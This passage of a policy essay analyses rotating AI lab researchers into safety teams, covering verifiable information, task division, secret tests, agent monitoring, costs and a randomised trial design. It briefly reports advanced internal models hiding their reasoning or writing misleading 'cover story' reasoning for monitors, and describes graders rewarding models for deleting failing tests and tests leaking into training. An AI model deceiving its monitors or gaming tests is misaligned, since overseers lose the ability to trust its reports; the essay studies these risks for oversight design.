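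However, this benefit depends on the colleague fully taking over the researcher's experiments. A colleague running them for only three months might prefer to leave an awkward problem for the researcher's return, particularly if the two are friends. A lab could get more of the benefit by permanently swapping researchers between training projects, without moving anyone to the safety team.

The same mechanism could also help inside the safety team. A researcher who knows that her successor will repeat some of her tests takes a risk if she plays down a bad result. But the loan officers worked for a bank that wanted to know about bad loans and punished officers who hid them. If research managers decide the safety researcher's promotion and are glad that the release went ahead, exposure by a successor may do little harm to her career.

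For rotation to discipline staff, successors also need information they can check. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020), a study of lending, distinguishes hard information, which a manager can verify, from soft information, which she can't. With hard information, a successor can prove that she found a problem her predecessor hid. With soft information, each can blame the other when a loan goes bad, so both have less reason to work hard. Bhowal and colleagues used data on individual loans to show that rotation can discipline staff but can also hurt performance.

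Much safety information is soft, meaning that it is difficult to verify. A researcher's sense that a model was behaving strangely in March is hard for anyone to check in June, and by then the lab may have trained a new version. Saved copies of the model, logged test results and written reasons for each decision would make more of this information verifiable. A lab that keeps poor records would get the disadvantages of rotation and little of the discipline that rotation can bring.

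### Robinson's criticism of OpenAI

In October 2026, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI's safety team and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. In three and a half years at the company, he had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he criticised OpenAI for releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems emerged. He thought this had become too dangerous as the systems grew more powerful.

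Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants. He calls for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). The idea, in one summary, is that one person's mistake should never be enough to cause a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

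OpenAI replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". A spokesperson also said that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Constantin notes that OpenAI did shelve a planned launch of Astra in the week Robinson's essay appeared, after the model failed the company's own safety tests, so those tests evidently had some power over releases.

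But testing is only one layer of protection. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese retelling of the essay, describes an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and a person stopped the training run two and a half hours later. The monitoring worked, but the human response took far longer than the 30 minutes that OpenAI's paging rule gives staff to show that an alarm is false.

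Redundancy, which Robinson discussed in another context, is a useful way to think about rotation. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous flaws. If their misses are independent, only about 1% of flaws get past both. If the second reviewer accepts whatever the first one decides, 10% still get through. A capabilities researcher on safety duty is likely to share many of her old team's assumptions, and she has a reason to accept its explanations. She helps the safety team do more work, but her review is a less independent check than a permanent member's would be.

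A rotating researcher can also help by missing different things from her permanent colleagues. Someone who has tuned training runs may recognise a flaw in the data that an evaluator would never think to look for. The lab loses most of this benefit if her review replaces a permanent colleague's instead of adding to it.

Robinson also complained about a lack of expertise. In the Chinese retelling, he says he never knowingly met a colleague with hands-on experience of flying aircraft safely, running reactors without a meltdown or helping the financial system grow without collapsing. Rotation would not add this experience, since it only moves people who already work at the lab. Hiring a few engineers from nuclear plants would, though they would have to learn how AI models fail.

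According to the same account, Robinson was already one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after three and a half years. Chambers wanted even temporary heads of audit to stay for five years. At a lab with this much turnover, permanent safety staff may not stay long, and filling some of their posts with people on three-month stints would make experience even scarcer.

### Which safety tasks researchers on a stint can do

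The evidence from banks and audit units suggests dividing safety work by how easily others can check it. If colleagues can run a researcher's test or repeat her attack on a safeguard, it matters little whom she hopes to please, because they will notice poor work. It matters more when she decides whether weak evidence justifies a delay, because nobody can easily tell whether her judgement is sensible or just convenient.

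| Task | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Building tests for known kinds of cheating | Researchers on a stint | Others can check whether the test works |
| Attacking safeguards to find weak points | Researchers on a stint | Others can repeat a successful attack |
| Reading suspicious transcripts | Researchers on a stint, with permanent staff rereading a sample | A second reader can catch what the first one missed or excused |
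| Investigating an incident | A permanent lead, with help from researchers whose teams were not involved | The conclusions may embarrass research managers |
| Keeping secret tests | Permanent staff | A returning researcher would take the answers back with her |
| Setting safety limits and advising on a release | Permanent staff | The decision depends on judgement and can cost research teams months |

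When a capabilities researcher on rotation attacks a safeguard, her colleagues can verify a successful attack. But if she reports that she tried for a month and found nothing, they can't tell whether the safeguard is strong or she gave up early. The lab should therefore give her failures less weight than her successes.

Rotation can also expose secret tests, a problem that auditors mostly don't have. A safety team may keep some tests hidden so that nobody trains a model to pass them. After three months on the team, a researcher may know what these tests measure and which behaviour triggers the monitors. When she goes back to tuning models, she could unintentionally train them to pass the tests, for instance by removing training examples that she remembers causing trouble. The model would then score better without being safer. This risk grows with each person who rotates, so the safety team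 would have to keep some tests from its temporary members, even though this makes their work less interesting and shows them that the team doesn't fully trust them.

Only permanent safety staff should advise on releases, even when a researcher on rotation knows the model best. She can write up her findings and argue for a delay, and a permanent colleague can then decide how much weight to give them. This also protects her if the research executive objects to a delay, because the colleague responsible for it is someone whose pay the executive doesn't set.

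## Designing a rotation for an AI lab: length, cost and a fair test

Leaving release decisions to permanent staff protects the safety team but limits what a lab gains from the researchers it sends there. The fifth premise is that this gain outweighs what the lab gives up. Whether it does depends heavily on how long newcomers take to become useful.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 capabilities researchers and 150 permanent safety staff, a newcomer needs six weeks to become useful, and one mentor can look after two newcomers. These figures are invented, but a lab could substitute its own.

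If every researcher serves 12 weeks every three years (156 weeks), about 77 of the 1,000 are on safety duty at any time. Each spends half her stint learning, which leaves about 38 doing useful work. The table compares this with a stint of 26 weeks every six years.

| | 12 weeks every three years | 26 weeks every six years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on duty at any time | 77 | 83 |
| Of these, already useful | 38 | 64 |
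| Mentors needed | 38 | 42 |
| Researchers who serve each year | 333 | 167 |
| Useful weeks in each stint | 6 | 20 |

Both schedules take about 8% of the capabilities researchers' time. The longer stint produces two thirds more useful work because the six weeks of learning are needed half as often, but the shorter one reaches twice as many people a year.

Counting mentors' time makes the short stint look worse. If a mentor spends half her time on her two newcomers, mentoring on the 12-week schedule takes up the equivalent of 19 full-time people from the safety team, while the rotation adds 38, a net gain of 19. On the 26-week schedule, mentoring takes up 21 and the rotation adds 64, a net gain of 43. If mentoring took all of a mentor's time, the 12-week schedule would add nothing to the team's output.

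Another problem with the long schedule is that many researchers would leave before their turn came. If turns are spread evenly over six years, someone who stays at the lab for three has a 50% chance of serving on safety duty. After three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson was one of its longest-serving employees.

A lab could avoid much of this trade-off between depth and reach by rotating only its team leads. Suppose the 1,000 researchers work in 40 teams of 25. If each lead serves 26 weeks every three years, about seven are on duty at any time and they need three or four mentors. Within three years, every team would have a lead who has done safety work, and the rotation would take less than 1% of researcher time. Each lead would need a deputy who could run the team for six months. But since supervisors seem to shape safety climate more than anyone else, this schedule probably offers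 the most benefit of the three for the time it takes.

### Setting the terms of a stint

The right length depends on what the lab wants the rotation to achieve. Twelve weeks may be enough to teach a researcher to spot hazards in her own work, while a modest project takes closer to 26. If she only needs to understand what evaluators need from her, she could watch them for a week. Sending all 1,000 researchers for one week a year would occupy 19 people at a time, though none of them would do useful safety work.

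A researcher on a full stint should do real tasks as early as possible. She could begin by investigating an old incident whose cause the team already knows, so that her mentor can see what she missed. After that, she could build a test for a known kind of cheating by models or attack a safeguard. A busy safety team will be tempted to have her observe instead, because that is easier to arrange.

A researcher's mentor should grade her rotation, and her research manager should not be able to change the grade. The mentor should include some known bad transcripts among the several hundred she reads and see how many she catches. This is better than giving her credit for each problem she finds, which would lead her to report trivial ones, or having her bosses reward clean results, which would lead her to report too few.

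The lab could then require a good grade before anyone becomes a team lead. Joint duty in the US military showed that promotion rules can change who serves, and that officers will collect credit for time served if time is all that counts. For researchers who don't want to lead a team, it may be enough to check that those who have served get promoted as often as those who haven't.

Some people will have good reasons not to go, such as illness or a new baby. At a busy lab, others will always be in the middle of an important training run. The lab could let each researcher postpone once, for up to six months, if someone outside the research division approves. It should also tell staff how many postponements it grants at each level of seniority, because they will notice if only junior people serve.

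On the 12-week schedule, temporary staff would make up about a third of the 227 people doing safety work. The lab therefore needs to fill the posts that should stay permanent, such as head of safety, before it assigns mentors.

Finally, the lab has to decide what authority a researcher keeps when she returns. It seems reasonable to let her hold a run for one day while someone outside her team answers her in writing. If all 333 people who return each year used that right once, each team would lose about eight days a year, but most people would probably never use it. She should also keep her access to the safety team's discussions, except those about secret tests.

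### Competition for speed

Labs compete on speed more directly than navies or electricity companies do. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). During those weeks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

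OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Senior people at two leading labs want everyone to slow down, so the obstacle is probably not that nobody there believes in the danger. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the risk of a race to the bottom, in which labs sacrifice safety to release the next product first.

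Giving up 8% of researcher time would set a lab back about a month each year if progress depended only on those researchers. The real loss is probably smaller, because colleagues and AI agents would take over some of the work. But a lab that did this alone would still lose ground to competitors, and labs that agreed to do it together might worry about antitrust law. Felstead lists restrictions on output among the legal concerns that safety collaboration can raise, and proposes legislation and official guidance to reduce labs' legal risk. A joint promise to move researchers off capabilities work could plausibly need such protection.

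### Methods that go out of date

The Navy's officers complained of having to relearn a specialty every couple of years, although the specialty had changed little in the meantime. A capabilities researcher would have far more to catch up on. According to METR data charted by the website Globaia, the length of software task that an AI agent can finish half the time has been doubling every 129 days. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. If that trend continued, task length would more than double during a 26-week stint and double eight times in the three years between two short stints.

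Even evaluators are struggling to keep up with AI progress. By April 2026, the best agents could handle tasks of about 17 hours, but METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) described abilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

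Even reading transcripts may become a less useful skill. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Some said the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning entirely or written misleading "cover story" reasoning for the people monitoring them. A researcher who learned in 2026 to look for cheating in a model's written reasoning might find none in 2029 and be falsely reassured.

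This counts against long gaps between stints more than against rotation itself. The lab could bring people back for a week each year to learn about new kinds of failure, which would take far less of their time than a second full stint. Attitudes should also go out of date more slowly than techniques, if they last at all.

### Access to restricted information

Labs closely guard information about their models, which affects who can do safety work and who can check it. METR had what it called unprecedented access to Anthropic's data. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

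A rotating researcher has an advantage here because she already works for the lab, but labs also restrict information internally. In August 2026 OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments, and a newcomer without access to them could not test the model that most needed testing. If her clearance took three weeks, she would lose a quarter of a 12-week stint. A lab should therefore arrange her access before she arrives and limit it to what her task requires.

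METR's experience also suggests a limit to what people can achieve in 12 weeks. Its specialists spent nearly that long on two main questions, whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of the change was due to AI, and still disagreed among themselves about parts of the answer.

### When AI systems do the research

The largest difference from other industries is that AI systems now do much of the work that capabilities researchers used to do. Anthropic divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each its Claude models did. According to Globaia's account of the results, Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad request and a person signed off on the result. Claude did none of the work entirely by itself.

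OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for each human workday. By this measure, people supply less than a quarter of the total effort. Rotating a researcher into safety work does not change the behavior of the agents that write her code and watch her runs, so rotation affects less of the work than it would have two years ago.

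On the other hand, each person now directs more of the work. OpenAI says that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Epoch AI, a research organisation that mapped the tasks of lab researchers, also found that people still choose what to work on and what to release. If a researcher tells several agents to report any suspicious jump in a score, her caution affects their work as well as her own. This again favours rotating the people who make decisions over rotating everyone.

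The agents also create a lot of safety work. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 of them working at once on its most-used internal platform. A monitor flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for possible slow harms, classifiers sorted these, and about 50 reached a human reviewer. If the 38 useful researchers on the 12-week schedule each read ten flagged transcripts a day, they would get through 1,900 a week, far more than 50 but still less than 2% of those flagged. They could at least check a random sample to see whether the classifiers were passing on the right ones.

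Moving researchers to safety without moving computing power would waste much of their time. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used 6% of its research and development computing power for safety. That figure understates safety's share, because the company counted work that helped both safety and capabilities as capabilities. If the invented lab added 77 people to its 150 safety staff without increasing their computing budget, each person would have a third less computing power. A researcher who spent her rotation waiting for processors might conclude, with some reason, that the lab didn't take safety work seriously.

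### Permanent staff, stopping power and protected reporting

The most direct alternative to rotation is to give the same posts to permanent safety staff. On the 12-week schedule, rotation takes 77 researchers away from their usual jobs at any time for a net gain of 19 full-time people. If the lab moved 77 posts to the safety team permanently, nearly all 77 people would be doing useful work at any time. Rotation therefore yields about 58 fewer person-years of useful work each year. That is about nine weeks for each of the 333 people who serve, made up of six weeks of learning and three weeks of a mentor's time.

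So the lasting change in each researcher has to be worth about nine weeks of a permanent specialist's work, or about 12 and a half weeks on the 26-week schedule. If a researcher stays more careful for three years, giving up nine weeks seems worthwhile, because catching one problem early could save the lab more than that. If her new attitude fades within six months, as the Norwegian recruits' did, nine weeks seems too much.

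This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of permanent staff, who also need training and don't always stay. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week of each other in February 2026. Still, a specialist who leaves after two years has done far more useful work for the lab than a researcher who rotates out after 12 weeks.

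Giving the head of safety the power to stop a run takes hardly any staff time, though it can cause long delays. OpenAI's experience suggests that most of the computing power can quickly be put to other uses. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the processors allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the fall.

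That makes stopping a run less disruptive but also less effective. The lab hardly slows down, and its researchers may start training another model that needs monitoring. But stopping the run does prevent a particular dangerous model from being trained further, which researchers' concern alone cannot guarantee.

Protected reporting is also cheap. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the dangers that worry AI staff aren't illegal. They cite Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Nobody seems to have measured whether better protection leads AI staff to report more, so the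 argument for it rests on cases like this one.

Many of the employees Mills describes already believed that unreleased models were too dangerous to release, and some feared that executives would put profits before safety. People who talk to reporters may be unusually worried, so we can't infer from this what most researchers think. But staff like these already hold the belief that rotation is meant to instill. Protected reporting and a head of safety with the power to act would give their warnings some effect.

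Rotation also works better at a lab where somebody can already stop a run and researchers know they won't lose their jobs for raising a concern. A researcher who returns with a well-founded worry needs both. It would make sense to put these cheaper measures in place first, and then ask whether the next 77 posts should go to a rotation or to permanent staff.

### Running a trial

A lab could test whether rotation works by choosing at random which teams go first. On the 12-week schedule, it has to rotate 1,000 people through 77 places over three years. It could send everyone from 20 randomly chosen teams in the first 18 months, and everyone from the other 20 afterwards. This would still take 77 places, but each early team would be missing about four of its 25 members at any time during that first period.

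The lab should pair teams that do similar work and draw lots within each pair to decide which rotates early. Without the pairing, the early group might by chance include most of the teams working on reinforcement learning, where models more often learn to cheat. The lab should also publish the order beforehand, so that a manager with a deadline can't quietly swap their team's place. To test compulsory rotation, it has to count everyone in an early team as part of the early group, including people it excused. Leaving them out would bring back the selection effect that the lottery removed.

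After the early teams finish, the lab should wait a year before sending the rest. It could then compare the two groups 30 months after the start, when everyone in the early group had been back at their usual work for at least a year. The wait would frustrate people who already believe in rotation, but it would spare the lab half the cost of the programme if it turned out not to work.

The lab could measure how many planted flaws each group finds. The safety team could introduce a fault into a small training run, such as a grader that gives a model full marks for deleting failing tests. It would record who reported the fault and how quickly, and remove it before anyone used the model. It could also check the logs for people who had opened the suspicious outputs and said nothing, to separate failing to notice a problem from failing to report it. If an AI agent spotted the fault, the lab should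 record whether the researcher acted on the warning.

The lab should also count the concerns that researchers raise. Random assignment makes this count easier to interpret, because both groups should start with about the same number of problems. Reviewers who don't know which team raised a concern could judge whether it was serious, and the lab should record how it responded.

Anonymous surveys before the trial and at 30 months would measure safety climate. They should include separate questions about how a researcher's lead treats warnings and how dangerous the researcher thinks AI is.

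The lab could also use the trial to compare rotation with a much cheaper measure, such as the private feedback that changed how the factory supervisors talked about safety. It would give this feedback to the leads of half the early teams and half the late ones, again chosen by lot. That makes four groups of ten teams, but the lab can still compare 20 teams with 20 for each measure, as long as neither measure greatly changes the effect of the other.

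### How small an effect the trial could detect

A survey of a thousand researchers gives less information than a thousand independent answers would, because people on the same team share a lead and a deadline and talk to each other, so their answers tend to be alike. The intra-team correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 when teammates' answers are no more alike than those of any two people at the lab, and 1 when everyone on a team gives the same answer. The calculation below assumes a correlation of 0.1 and teams of 25.

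- Loss from similarity within teams: 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4
- Effective sample: 1,000 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 294 people, or 147 in each group
- Smallest detectable effect: (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/147 + 1/147) ≈ 0.33 standard deviations

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.

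For comparison, the 14-percentage-point effect of mixed squads on Norwegian recruits' views of mixed teams is about 0.28 standard deviations, because recruits split roughly evenly on the question. The trial would have only about a two-in-three chance of detecting an effect that large. If it detected no effect, that could mean either that rotation had failed or that the lab was too small for the trial to detect a benefit.

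Doubling each team to 50 people would lower the smallest detectable effect only from 0.33 to 0.30, while doubling the number of teams to 80 would lower it to 0.23. Few labs have 80 research teams, so it may be better for two labs to run the same trial and pool their results. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models in a pilot, and sharing anonymous survey scores should be easier than sharing models. Adjusting for each team's pre-trial survey answers would also help detect smaller effects.

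For the same reason, losing half the survey answers would raise the smallest detectable effect only to about 0.37. Bias is the greater danger, because the people who don't reply, or who have left for a competitor, may be the ones who most resented their rotation.

Planted flaws need more care, because a whole team can find or miss the same one. If each team had one flaw and about half of all flaws were found, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 44 percentage points or more between the groups. Ten flaws per team would lower this to about 19 points if results within a team were correlated at 0.1. But by the tenth flaw, researchers would probably be looking for planted ones, so the lab should spread them over the whole 30 months.

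A trial that rotated only team leads would be much cheaper, because it would need about 7 places at a time instead of 77. The lab would send 20 randomly chosen leads for 26 weeks each and compare their teams with those of the other 20 leads. Because the survey covers everyone on the team, the trial would directly test whether a lead's new attitude spreads. A lab that wanted to try rotation could sensibly start with this trial.

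The lab should have an outsider hold the list of planted flaws and the survey data, since its executives may want the trial to succeed or to fail. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Evaluators like these could run the lottery and publish the result. They could publish under terms like those in METR's agreement with Anthropic, which allowed the company to redact confidential material but allowed METR to disclose that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it.
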